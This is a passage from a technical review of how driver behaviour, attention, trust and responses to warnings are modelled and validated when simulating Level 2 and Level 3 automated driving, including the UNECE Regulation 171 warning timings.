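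*A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention* (Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel, 2022) uses a later version of the model to simulate takeovers from highly automated driving, which corresponds to Level 3. In a simple scenario that called for a move to the right, the simulated driver had checked the road ahead after 3.6 seconds on average and the right lane after 4.8. It decided to move at 4.9 seconds, checked the mirror or looked over its shoulder, and changed lanes at 6.6. The table compares the model's decision times with those of real drivers.

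| Scenario | Real drivers, average | Model, average | Slowest real driver | Slowest model run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, simple | 5.06 s | 4.92 s | 12.42 s | 6.48 s |
| Move right, complex | 5.34 s | 9.20 s | 12.63 s | 13.02 s |
| Keep following, simple | 5.09 s | 5.94 s | 9.70 s | 6.52 s |
| Keep following, complex | 5.11 s | 5.95 s | 23.54 s | 7.12 s |
| Move left, simple | 4.84 s | 4.63 s | 10.25 s | 6.08 s |
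| Move left, complex | 5.69 s | 4.63 s | 21.10 s | 6.18 s |

The average times for simulated and real drivers agree to within about a second in five of the six scenarios. In the complex move to the right, the model was almost 4 seconds too slow because it had more traffic to check, while real drivers were hardly slower than in the simple version. The more serious problem for safety testing is that the simulated drivers are too similar. In most scenarios, none of them is as slow as the slowest real drivers.

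Deng, Cao and colleagues, in *Modeling Driver Take-Over Reaction Time and Emergency Response Time*, combined ACT-R with a queueing network, in which pieces of information queue for the same mental resource. The model's typical error was 0.5 seconds. This is more impressive than the same error from a fitted model, because they did not adjust any parameters to match the human data, although they wrote the rules for the driver's skills by hand.

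A related architecture uses equations instead of the simulation. Tan and Zhang, in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Driver Response Time*, used it to model unhurried Level 3 takeovers before a motorway exit. Their model adds the time a driver takes to look at the road after the request, the time spent alternating between the road and another task, and the time to act. It accounted for 97% of the response time in a preliminary simulator study. Drivers wait longer when they have more time, so even a crude model based on the time available would probably explain much of the variation.

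All these takeover models begin with a request from the car. To use one for a silent failure, a modeller would have to add a rule for when the driver intervenes without a request. The rule "if an obstacle is ahead, take over" already assumes that the driver won't wait for the car to brake.

### Too much to do, or too little

Calvert and van Arem, at Delft University of Technology, calculate the driver's awareness from the amount of mental work. They give the driver a capacity of 1 and add up the demands of all current tasks. Awareness is complete when total demand is between 0.5 and 0.8 of capacity. It falls when demand is higher, because the driver is overloaded, and also when demand is lower, because attention drifts. The response time is then:

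response time = 0.6 s + 1.4 s × (1 − awareness)

Following another vehicle at a two-second gap places a demand of 0.6 on the driver. An unexpected takeover adds 1.2, which falls steadily to zero as the driver adjusts. The table uses these values.

| Situation | Total demand | Awareness | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver has just received control | 1.8 | 0.58 | 1.18 s |
| Halfway through adjusting | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 s |
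| Fully adjusted | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 s |
| Driving manually with little traffic | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.74 s |

Calvert and van Arem simulated a Level 2 car whose driver receives control when the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill. The driver stopped in time with 4 or 3 seconds between vehicles but crashed with 2.4 seconds. A manual driver in equally dense traffic did not crash.

This crash illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about real drivers. Calvert and van Arem call several values arbitrary, and they chose the awareness values so that the model would behave as expected. They also assume the driver has no driving task while the automation is on, and they leave out inattention before the takeover, so the model omits the driver supervision that Level 2 automation depends on.

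Reduced awareness also distorts what the driver perceives. With an awareness of 0.58, the driver sees a 60-metre gap as 35 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s as 5.8 m/s. Since both shrink by the same proportion, the perceived time to collision stays correct. If this model were connected to one based on looming, overload would therefore slow the driver's response without changing the driver's judgement of urgency.

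### Believing the wrong thing about the car

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) represents mode confusion as a difference between the car's actual mode and the driver's belief about it. In a hidden Markov model, the true state changes over time and nobody observes it directly. The driver has to infer the mode from signals such as icons and the car's movements.

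As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system has dropped into stand-by, but the driver thinks there is only a 2% chance that it has. The car then drifts towards the edge of the lane. The driver believes that such a drift is 25 times as likely in stand-by as when the system is steering. Multiplying the odds of 2 to 98 by 25 gives 50 to 98, so the driver now thinks there is a 34% chance that the system is in stand-by.

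Next, the driver looks at the display and sees a grey icon. A driver who knows the icons considers grey 19 times as likely in stand-by as in the other mode, so their estimated probability of stand-by rises from 34% to 91% and they take the wheel. For a driver who thinks grey is equally likely in either mode, the probability stays at 34%. Both drivers saw the same icon, so a record of their gaze would not reveal the difference in their understanding.

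Beliefs about what the car can do are harder to correct. If a driver thinks the car brakes for everything, but it brakes only for moving vehicles, normal stops in traffic will never reveal the mistake, because they are consistent with the false belief. The instructions and the display could correct it, but explicit warnings often failed to do so on the test track.

*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) shows how drivers' beliefs about an automated system might lead them to rely on it too much. Drivers form these beliefs from the information the system gives them, and trust develops from the beliefs. Trust, self-confidence and perceived risk together determine how much drivers rely on the system. The model also includes risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels safer. To use the model in a simulation, an engineer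 would have to quantify each of these links.

### How trust rises and falls

Experiments agree fairly well on how trust changes with experience. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), trust in automation rises a little after each success, falls more sharply after a failure, and stabilizes with repeated use. These findings cover automation in general. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) measured trust at successive intersections during a drive and found that it recovered more slowly after errors than it had first grown. People also differed so much that a single model may not suit everyone.

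*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) reports a study of 122 participants by Mishler and Chen, in which trust fell after takeover requests as well as after malfunctions.

Modellers have turned such findings into update rules for decades. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes an early one by Lee and Moray, which calculates trust from its previous level, how well the task is going and whether the automation has failed. A more recent model represents trust as a Beta distribution. In a simple version, good and bad experiences add to separate scores, and average trust is the good score divided by the sum of the two. The table uses illustrative values, with an uneventful drive adding 1 to the good score and an error adding 5 to the bad score.

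| Experience | Good score | Bad score | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driver | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| After 10 uneventful drives | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| After one error | 13 | 7 | 0.65 |
| After 10 more uneventful drives | 23 | 7 | 0.77 |

The first 10 drives raised trust by 0.27, but the 10 after the error raised it by only 0.12. If the error had come after 100 uneventful drives, trust would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.94. With these settings, one error a year would hardly make a driver more careful. It is unclear whether real drivers forgive an error so easily after months without trouble, because most trust experiments last for one session.

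*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) uses a different rule, fitted to ratings from an online study. The rule multiplies the current level of trust by one number, then adds a second number and noise to get the next level. Both numbers depend on what happened on the road and whether the person took over. Trust tended to rise when people left the automation on, and to stay level or fall when they took over. The takeover may not be the cause, since people may take over because they have just seen something they dislike.

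For Level 2, a trust model should count only the errors that the driver notices. If the car fails to detect a vehicle on the hard shoulder while the driver is reading a message, and nothing happens, the driver experiences another uneventful drive. Inattention can therefore keep trust higher than it should be, and a model that lowers trust after every error would not capture this effect.

Trust also has to change what the simulated driver does. Tan and Zhang cite two studies in which drivers with more trust took longer to take over. But nobody has established how much longer a driver with a trust of 0.87 looks away, or how much looming that driver discounts. Other states may influence some people more than trust does. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, put 20 people in a Level 3 simulator and fitted a separate model to each. They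 identified which of three states (trust, perceived risk and workload) influenced each person's reliance on the automation.

### What researchers have measured and what they assume

A working simulation combines measured relations with assumptions, and its output does not distinguish between them.

| Link in the model | What researchers have measured | What modellers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Automation to gaze | Drivers look at in-car screens for longer at Level 2 | That they do so because they tolerate more uncertainty |
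| Workload to response | Heavy traffic and some secondary tasks slow takeovers, mostly at Level 3 | The shape of the awareness curve and nearly all its values |
| Display to mode belief | Little that could supply the probabilities | How strongly each icon or movement changes the belief |
| Errors to trust | Trust falls sharply and recovers slowly, mostly within one session | That the same rule holds over months of Level 2 driving |
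| Trust to behaviour | Drivers with more trust tend to respond later | How far a given rise in trust lengthens glances or delays braking |

An engineer can deal with the assumptions by varying them. If a new warning prevents crashes in the model whether a noticed error lowers trust by 0.05 or by 0.30, the exact size of that drop does not matter much in deciding whether to use the warning. If the result depends on the size of the drop, the engineer knows to measure it next.

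### The BERTHA modules

The EU project BERTHA has released some modules of a driver model for other researchers to use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Modelling holistic, personal, and cultural aspects of human driving* (2026), the modules were available in March through an open-source hub and in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

IBV (2026), the Spanish institute that coordinates the project, describes the modules. The perception module uses machine learning to reproduce how people distribute their gaze, based on hours of real driving by dozens of people. The cognition module has one part that assesses risk and another that chooses what to do, both adapted from COSMODRIVE. Another module covers states such as fatigue and stress, and a further one covers the driver's control actions. To represent different types of driver, the project surveyed 4,689 people and defined eight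 archetypes, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

IBV reports that the project validated the modules with simulator and real-world data, but its announcement gives no error figures. The project's main aim is to make automated vehicles drive more like humans, so the modules represent a person who is driving. A researcher modelling a driver who supervises a Level 2 system could reuse the gaze and risk modules, but would have to add the car's mode, the driver's beliefs about it and the decision to take over.

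### Language models as drivers

A modeller can also do without a theory and use a general-purpose language model as the driver. Mohammad and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two cars approached a merge point on a simple track, each controlled by a separate copy of the same model. Once per simulated second, the program sent each copy the speeds and distances as text and received a plan for accelerating or braking. The researchers compared about 110 runs per model with 962 human trials.

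| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap when merging | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Effect of arriving faster, for the same expected lead at the merge | Less likely to go first | No clear effect | More likely to go first |

Gemini matched the average human gap almost exactly but crashed in a quarter of its runs, so matching a single average is weak evidence that a simulated driver is realistic. Both models adjusted their speed in bursts, as people do, and were more likely to go first when they were further ahead, but neither responded to differences in speed as people did.

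Changes to the prompt also had unexpected effects. Removing the instruction to behave like a human reduced Gemini's collision rate to 14.5%. Removing the model's previous plan made o3 respond to speed in a more human way, but disrupted Gemini's driving. A prompt tuned for one language model may therefore not work for its successor. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones might perform differently.

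The experiment covered manual driving, and the language models received exact numbers without interruption. A simulated driver supervising automation would need a limited view of the road and a reason to stop watching it. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (2025) tested gaze prediction, which might help. It gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro an image of the road and maps of where a driver had looked in the previous five frames, and had them predict the map for the current frame. Gaze often changes little from one frame to the next, so a model could score well by copying the last map.

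The takeover model by Sun and colleagues is easier to interpret than a language model because it represents human limits explicitly. But the participants in their experiment had an average age of 23, so the model may not represent older drivers.

### Choosing an approach

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how the models work and how researchers have tested them.

| Approach | Data needed | Can an engineer see why the driver acted? | Speed | Prediction for an interface nobody has used |
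|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded glances | Many recordings from a similar car | No | Very fast | None |
| Switching probabilities | Gaze recordings for each mode | Only partly | Very fast | None without new recordings |
| Learned gaze choice (Jokinen and colleagues) | Moderate, to set noise and preferences | Mostly | Slow to train, then fast | Good in principle for screen layout; untested for new warnings |
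| COSMODRIVE and ACT-R | Little for fitting, but much expert knowledge | Yes | Moderate | Possible if the modeller writes the right rules |
| Demand and capacity | Little to run, much to justify the values | Yes | Fast enough for whole traffic streams | Only if someone estimates the new demand |
| Mode belief and trust | Repeated ratings or tests of understanding | Yes | Very fast | Possible if someone estimates how drivers read the signals |
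| Language model | None for fitting, but human data for checking | Not reliably, though it offers explanations | Slow and costly | Can read a description of the interface; untested |

Predicting how drivers will behave with a new interface is the most useful of these abilities and the least proven. Jokinen and colleagues point out that a model built from hand-written rules reproduces only the adaptations its author thought of. An ACT-R driver model will not learn to ignore a silent reminder unless somebody writes a rule for ignoring it. A model that learns from rewards could learn to do this without such a rule, if its simulated car gave reminders and ignoring them carried no immediate penalty.

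An engineer can use one approach or combine several. A learned gaze model may be enough to compare two touchscreen menus. To study a silent failure, the engineer could take glances from recordings of a similar car, give the simulated driver a belief about what the car can do, and use that belief to set how much looming the driver discounts. The engineer would still have to estimate the belief, which in this case largely determines whether the driver brakes in time.

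## How is an interface represented in a simulation?

A simulation can represent an interface as a state machine, without drawing a dashboard. The state machine specifies the states the interface can be in, the triggers that move it between them, the signals the driver receives in each state, and the delays involved. The driver model takes these signals as input, and its actions serve as triggers.

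The UNECE rules for driver control assistance systems (DCAS) divide stand-by into passive, in which the system could start assisting at once, and inactive, in which something prevents it from doing so. The rules do not require separate displays for the two, so both may share an icon. A simulation therefore needs separate variables for the car's actual mode, what the display shows, and what the driver believes.

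The delays in detecting that a driver has looked away, and in the driver's response to a warning, are easy to leave out of a simulation. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone. The camera software takes 0.3 seconds to detect this and then starts a 5-second timer, so the warning tone sounds after 5.3 seconds. The driver notices the tone 0.4 seconds later and takes another 0.3 seconds to look up, so their eyes return to the road after 6 seconds. If the simulation had the driver look up at exactly 5 seconds, it would overstate the warning's effect by one second, or 30 metres of travel at 108 km/h.

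### The warning sequence in Regulation 171

The original text of UNECE Regulation 171 sets deadlines for warning a disengaged driver at speeds above 10 km/h. The table lists them as cumulative times, counted from when the system judges that the driver has looked away or let go of the wheel.

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 5 s | 5 s, or up to 10 s if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road | Visual; an eyes-on request also needs sound or vibration, unless the driver has certainly seen it |
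| Escalated request | 8 s | 15 to 20 s | Adds sound or vibration if not already present |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | No separate deadline | Visual plus sound or vibration, instructing the driver to take control immediately |
| Start of the automatic stop | 18 s | 25 to 30 s | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 30 m/s, a car whose driver never looks up travels 540 metres before it begins to slow. If it then slows at a gentle 2 m/s², it needs another 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. The simulation has to keep running until the car stops, because it can still hit something while it is slowing.

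These are the latest permitted times. A manufacturer may warn sooner, skip a stage or give several warnings at once, so a simulation of a particular car should use that car's own settings. Many Level 2 cars in Europe are also approved under an older rule, UN Regulation 79. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) explains that this rule requires a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after at most 30. According to Mütze's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024), the system switches itself off after a further 30 seconds, and the rule does not require it to check the driver's gaze.

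Each request also needs a condition that ends it. A hands-on request ends when the driver places a hand on the wheel, and an eyes-on request ends when the driver looks at a relevant part of the road scene. A direct control alert ends only when the driver has taken over the steering, or both steering and speed, as instructed. In the simulation, taking over changes who is driving, whereas the other two responses leave the automation on.

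The look that ends an eyes-on request must last long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. If a car used the minimum and a simple timer, a driver could look up for 0.2 seconds after every 4.9 seconds of reading and never receive a request, despite looking away 96% of the time. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose how. One option is to require a longer look at the road after several glances away. The simulation must include the actual rule, because a driver model that learns from experience may find the loophole.

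The state machine also has to record automatic stops for the whole trip. If a driver's prolonged disengagement triggers more than one, the car has to block the system until the next start.

### Timings in the amended versions

UNECE has amended Regulation 171 in several series of amendments, so an engineer has to know which series a car was approved under. *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), summarises the 01 series. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted this series in March 2025, and the ministry expected it to take effect that September. It permits hands-off lane keeping on motorways, where the car asks for hands on the wheel only under certain conditions. The state machine therefore has to turn the hands-on timer on or off depending on the road. A car that starts lane changes by itself must not begin one during an eyes-on request.

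In May 2026 a UN working party adopted further changes to the 01 series and sent them to a vote in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists several new times:

- The car may not start a manoeuvre if it has judged the driver disengaged for more than 2 seconds.
- On "highway-like" roads, the car may withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h, but must request hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a road ends. At that speed, the car covers about 250 metres in 7 seconds.
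- Looking at the dashboard, which never counts as watching the road in the original text, apparently becomes acceptable for up to 3 seconds.

The 3-second dashboard allowance could change when a simulated driver receives an eyes-on request. A driver staring at the dashboard would get the request after 8 seconds if the 5-second clock started only when the allowance ran out, but after 5 seconds if it started with the glance. Before simulating the rule, an engineer has to determine from the legal text when the clock starts.

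The draft 02 series extends manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that it permits them hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all types of road. The working party adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft mentions enhanced monitoring and warning strategies but gives no times in seconds. The original deadlines should therefore be checked before they are applied to a car approved under either later series.

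A European car may have another gaze warning. EU rules on distraction warnings, which apply to cars with and without Level 2 systems, set a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, extendable by 1.5 seconds in exceptional situations. Mütze points out that the rules require only that a car detect long looks towards the lap or feet, so a driver reading a phone in their lap could get a warning earlier than one using a touchscreen. The simulation also has to specify what happens when two warnings coincide. UNECE requires a car to give priority to the most urgent message.

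### The monitor needs its own model

The driver model determines where the driver is actually looking. A separate model of the driver monitoring system should estimate this as the car's sensors would, and only this estimate should start the timer for warnings. Otherwise the simulation would assume that the car detects the driver's gaze without error.

Cars detect hands on the wheel in different ways, with different errors. ISO mentions sensors that measure steering force and sensors that detect contact. A force sensor can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, which causes a false alarm. In some cars, according to Mütze, a weight attached to the wheel can pass for a hand, which causes a missed detection of hands-off driving. Other difficulties arise with cameras, including differences between drivers and changing light.

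How irritating a driver monitor is depends on the driver as well as on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of glances longer than 5 seconds and gives one false alarm an hour. A driver who makes seven such glances an hour gets 6.3 justified warnings and one false one, so about 14% of the warnings are false. For a careful driver who makes one such glance an hour, about 53% are false, which gives this driver more reason to distrust the monitor despite needing it less.

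The simulation should also reproduce how errors cluster. A 10% miss rate could mean that the camera misses one long glance in ten for every driver, or that it works for nine drivers in ten and never works for the tenth, perhaps because of their sunglasses. The average is the same, but in the second case the gaze warning does not protect one driver in ten at any point in the journey. A monitor that detects that it cannot find the eyes should prevent the system from activating, so a wrong reading with high confidence is the more dangerous error.

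Even a brief error by the camera software can delay a warning, or prevent it if the driver looks up first. Suppose the software wrongly registers a look at the road, long enough to restart the warning timer, on average once in every 10 seconds of looking away. The chance of at least one such error during a 5-second glance away from the road is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

UNECE acknowledges that current monitors cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving. ISO divides driver readiness into availability (such as being awake and able to move), engagement in the driving task, and the intention to intervene. A simulated driver can have a variable for each of these, but the simulated monitor must not read them directly. On the test track, a gaze monitor would have classified nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle as engaged. If the simulated car warned such drivers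 for inattention, it would have an ability that the real car lacks.

### From signal to response

Once the car has given a warning, the driver has to notice it, understand it and comply. A simple model gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a driver looking at a phone has a 30% chance of noticing a silent warning on the dashboard and a 95% chance if it comes with a tone. If 90% of those who notice the warning understand it, and 80% of those who understand it comply, the silent warning works 22% of the time and the warning with a tone works 68% of the time.

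**Modality.** The type of signal mainly affects whether and how quickly the driver notices it, depending on what the driver is doing. A visual message works poorly when the driver is looking elsewhere, and loud music can make a tone hard to hear. Yoon and colleagues measured the benefit of adding vibration in Level 3 automation. A model can represent this benefit as a higher chance of noticing the signal, a shorter delay, or both. The distinction matters for safety because a shorter average delay does not help drivers who never notice the signal.

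A driver may hear a tone but mistake an eyes-on request for a hands-on request. They then put a hand on the wheel and keep reading, so the warning continues. A model with a single "responds to warning" variable would record this as a success. The model should instead specify whether the driver moves their eyes, hands or feet, based on what the driver believes the signal means.

An early warning leaves more time to respond, but it also interrupts drivers who were about to look up anyway. Drivers may also look up too briefly for the warning to help. In the accumulation model of the stationary vehicle, a driver who looks up for 0.2 seconds when 3 seconds remain before impact accumulates only 0.07 of the 0.5 needed to start braking. That look could meet the monitor's criterion for attention without making the driver aware of the danger.

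Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, whereas an annoyed driver still notices the signal but chooses to ignore it or switch the system off. A more conspicuous tone might overcome habituation but increase annoyance, so using a model that combines the two could lead to the wrong remedy. Mueller and colleagues observed that new Tesla drivers learned to let silent reminders run while avoiding the louder ones. The modelled effect of repetition should therefore depend on what happens when the driver ignores each stage of the warning.

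### How many glances does a warning reach?

An engineer choosing between a 5-second and a 3-second trigger might begin by calculating how many glances last long enough to set each one off. Suppose glances away from the road last 1.5 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution. As in the simplest switching model of gaze, the driver's chance of looking back then never depends on how long they have already looked away. The share of glances that outlast a trigger of *T* seconds is:

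share = e^(−*T* ÷ 1.5)

This gives 3.6% of glances for the 5-second trigger and 13.5% for the 3-second trigger. Mütze cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues in which glances longer than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. In this example, 26% of glances last that long. The 5-second trigger reaches about one in seven of these potentially dangerous glances, and the 3-second trigger reaches about half.

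Real glance durations may have a longer tail than the exponential distribution, with more short glances and more very long ones. The table compares the exponential distribution with a lognormal one that has the same average of 1.5 seconds, a median of 0.91 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of the duration. The time saved is calculated as if every driver who has not already looked up does so exactly 1 second after the warning.

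| | Exponential | Longer tail |
|---|---|---|
| Glances longer than 3 s | 13.5% | 11.6% |
| Glances longer than 5 s | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Glances longer than 10 s | 0.13% | 0.83% |
| Average time a 5 s glance would still continue | 1.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Looking away prevented by a 5 s trigger, per 1,000 glances | 27 s | 104 s |
| Looking away prevented by a 3 s trigger, per 1,000 glances | 104 s | 196 s |

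With the longer tail, the 3-second trigger reaches only 2.6 times as many glances as the 5-second trigger, instead of 3.8 times. The 5-second trigger becomes far more useful, because the glances it interrupts would otherwise have lasted longer. Both distributions have the same average, so the engineer has to measure the tail, where Morando and colleagues found the main change with Autopilot.

The calculation so far assumes that drivers respond to every warning. Suppose instead that each warning makes the driver 1% less likely to respond to the next. If glance durations are exponentially distributed, the 3-second trigger gives 135 warnings in 1,000 glances, and the chance of a response falls to 26%. The 5-second trigger gives 36 warnings, and the chance falls to 70%. At those response rates, the 3-second trigger prevents 27 seconds of looking away per 1,000 glances and the 5-second trigger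 prevents 19, so the earlier trigger loses most of its advantage.

If each warning instead reduces the chance of a response by 2%, the order reverses, and the 3-second trigger prevents 7 seconds while the 5-second trigger prevents 13. The choice of trigger thus depends on how quickly drivers habituate, which an engineer would usually have to guess. Drivers might also learn to keep their glances short to avoid early warnings, a benefit that the calculation leaves out.

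### HMIway-env: a driver who can accept alerts

In *HMIway-env*, Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute built a simulation in which the car learns when to alert a distracted driver. They extended an existing motorway traffic simulator by adding a driver who switches between attentive and distracted. While distracted, the driver repeats their last action, such as speeding up or keeping the same speed.

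At each time step, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability *β*, and a distracted driver becomes attentive with probability *α*. An alert changes both for a fixed number of steps:

- chance of becoming distracted = *β* − *γ*, but at least 0
- chance of becoming attentive = *α* + *γ*, but at most 1

The value of *γ* represents how willing the driver is to be influenced. A new alert restarts the period during which it works.

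Gopinath and colleagues compared two types of driver in a merging scenario. Both had an *α* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.4, so without alerts they would be distracted 40% of the time in the long run. The unreceptive driver had a *γ* of 0.1. While an alert is working, this driver's chances become 0.7 and 0.3, which would lower the long-run share of time distracted to 30%. The receptive driver had a *γ* of 1, so an alert ends distraction at the next step and prevents it from returning until the effect expires.

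In the simulations, the total penalty for distraction was roughly four to eight times as high for the unreceptive driver as for the receptive one. This follows largely from the chosen values of *γ* and is little evidence of how real drivers behave. More surprisingly, the receptive driver came closer to a collision, even though the researchers had set that driver to be more cautious. The minimum time to collision with the vehicle ahead was about 0.2 seconds for the receptive driver and about 0.5 seconds for the unreceptive one. The researchers suggest that a receptive driver and the car can together follow more closely with confidence. The result gives safety engineers a reason not to use reduced distraction as the only measure of success.

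The training method may contribute to this. A single program learned both the driver's actions and the car's alerts, with rewards for speed, avoiding crashes and using few alerts. The simulated driver and car therefore adapted to each other during training, unlike a real driver and a newly bought car. The two driver types also differed in both caution and receptiveness, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these traits.

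To check whether the driving looked realistic, the researchers showed 500 people with American driving licences eight clips of cars drawn as coloured rectangles seen from above. People generally rated the more distracted driving as less safe, but not consistently. On a scale from 1 (very safe) to 4 (not at all safe), the cautious driver scored 2.28 with no distraction, 3.40 with a *β* of 0.2, and 2.24 with a *β* of 0.4. An awkward lane change in one clip apparently affected the ratings more than the setting the clip was meant to illustrate. The survey tested how the driving looked to others, so it provided no evidence on how people respond to alerts.

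The simulated human is always in full control of the car, so the model does not represent Level 2. Adapting it would require more than a new alert, because Level 2 automation continues to steer and brake when the driver is distracted, and the distraction becomes dangerous only if the automation makes an error. The published equations also omit monitoring errors. They omit habituation too, since *γ* stays the same after any number of alerts, though Gopinath and colleagues name alarm fatigue as a possible extension. The program is more useful for comparing ideas about when to alert a driver than for predicting crashes.

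### The V4SAFETY warning model

As part of its work on assessing safety measures, the European project V4SAFETY specified a probabilistic model of drivers' responses to forward collision warnings, intended for its partners' simulations. The project's report to the EU, published by CORDIS, gives neither the model's equations nor any results for it, and the public deliverables listed in CORDIS's *Vehicles and VRU Virtual eValuation of Road Safety* do not include the model. The report is therefore evidence that the project considered such a model necessary, but not that the model predicts behaviour well.

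In a probabilistic model, the same warning can lead to different responses from one run to the next. In the earlier example of a car that detects a stationary vehicle at 80 metres, the driver had 0.8 seconds to start braking after the warning. If every simulated driver takes exactly 1 second, the warning never prevents the crash. If response times instead follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm, 29% of drivers brake in time. If one driver in ten also fails to notice the warning, the figure drops to 26%.

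These numbers are illustrative, and a model for Level 2 would need different ones. A person driving manually already controls the speed and has a foot near the pedals, whereas a supervising driver may hear the collision warning and wait for the car to brake, especially since UNECE requires every car with a DCAS to have automatic emergency braking. The probability of responding should therefore depend on what the driver expects the car to do, which a model fitted to manual driving would not include.

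### Testing an interface with people

Participants can show what a warning means to them. Schömig and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for testing Level 2 interfaces with participants. ISO's considerations for validating Level 2 driver monitoring cover a wider range of evidence, including what drivers do without monitoring, how well monitoring reduces unwanted behaviour, how driver and car cope together in realistic difficult scenarios, and the effect on safety in the field.

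A simulator experiment could compare a group of participants who have the monitoring system with a group who don't. After some uneventful driving, the automation would fail to respond to a hazard. The researchers would record gaze, hand position and the driver's response, then ask participants what they thought each signal meant. A difference in how much the two groups looked away would show that the warnings change behaviour, but only the response to the hazard would show whether the change helps.

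In such an experiment, participants have to look away long enough to trigger warnings. With exponential glances averaging 1.5 seconds and 200 glances an hour, a participant would trigger a 5-second warning about seven times an hour. If they ignored the warnings, they would reach the 8-second escalation only about once an hour. Researchers can give participants a reading task to get more data on how people respond to warnings, but they then can't measure how often people would look away by choice.

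A study with few participants can miss misunderstandings, just as it can miss crashes. If all 20 participants interpret a message correctly, up to 14% of drivers could still misread it, at 95% confidence. But if five of the 20 make the same mistake, the designer has good reason to change the message, even without knowing exactly how many drivers would make it.

The table matches each question to a suitable method.

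| Question about the interface | Suitable method | What the method leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car give each warning on time? | A script that moves the simulated eyes and hands | Whether anybody responds |
| How many long glances would a new trigger reach? | Recorded glances with a model of the monitor | Whether the new trigger changes the glances |
| Which alert strategies are worth developing? | A learning simulation such as HMIway-env | Whether real drivers accept the alerts as assumed |
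| How many crashes might a warning prevent? | A probabilistic response model with reconstructed crashes | Whether the response probabilities hold at Level 2 |
| Do people notice and understand a new signal? | Participants in a driving simulator | Rare mistakes and long-term habits |
| Do people learn to ignore it or switch it off? | Participants driving their own or borrowed cars for weeks | Rare crashes |

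A simulator experiment can supply a model with the probabilities that a driver notices and understands a tone, but habituation is harder to measure this way. A one-hour session with seven warnings cannot show how a driver responds to the five-hundredth warning, and in the worked comparison that response determined which trigger was better.

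## How can a driver model be validated?

In the worked comparison of two gaze warnings, which design was better depended on how quickly the simulated driver stopped responding to tones. Before relying on such a result, an engineer has to verify, calibrate and validate the model. Verification checks whether the program does what its author intended. Calibration adjusts the model's parameters to fit a set of data. Validation tests whether the model represents reality well enough for a stated use.

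Verification needs no human data. In the accumulation model of the stationary vehicle, a hand calculation shows that an attentive driver with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 responds after 1.97 seconds. A program that updates the driver's total every tenth of a second gives 2.0 seconds, which is close enough. With updates every half second, it gives 2.5 seconds, and the car travels 16 metres further before the driver brakes. Both programs use the same theory, so an engineer who compared the half-second version with real drivers would blame the theory for an error caused by the update interval. CORDIS's *Integrated 4D driver modelling under uncertainty* lists the products of i4Driving, the EU project on human driving models, which include a library of small tests for catching coding errors.

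A driver model can only be validated for a particular use. A gaze model that is good enough for comparing touchscreen menus may be too crude to predict how many drivers will fail to notice a braking lorry.

### Four levels of validation

| Level | Question | Suitable data | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mechanism | Does one part of the model, such as the response to looming, react to its inputs as people do? | Experiments that vary one thing at a time | Response time at different levels of urgency; fitted parameters in different conditions |
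| Whole response over time | Does the simulated driver choose the right action and carry it out as people do? | Recordings from simulators, test tracks and roads | Type of manoeuvre; braking and steering over time; lowest time to collision |
| Distribution across drivers | Are slow, distracted and passive drivers as common as in reality? | Many drivers who face the same situation | Percentiles; share of drivers who miss a deadline |
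| Crash outcomes | Are simulated crashes as frequent and as severe as real ones? | Reconstructed crashes, with the rules for including them in the database | Crash rate; impact speed; injury risk |

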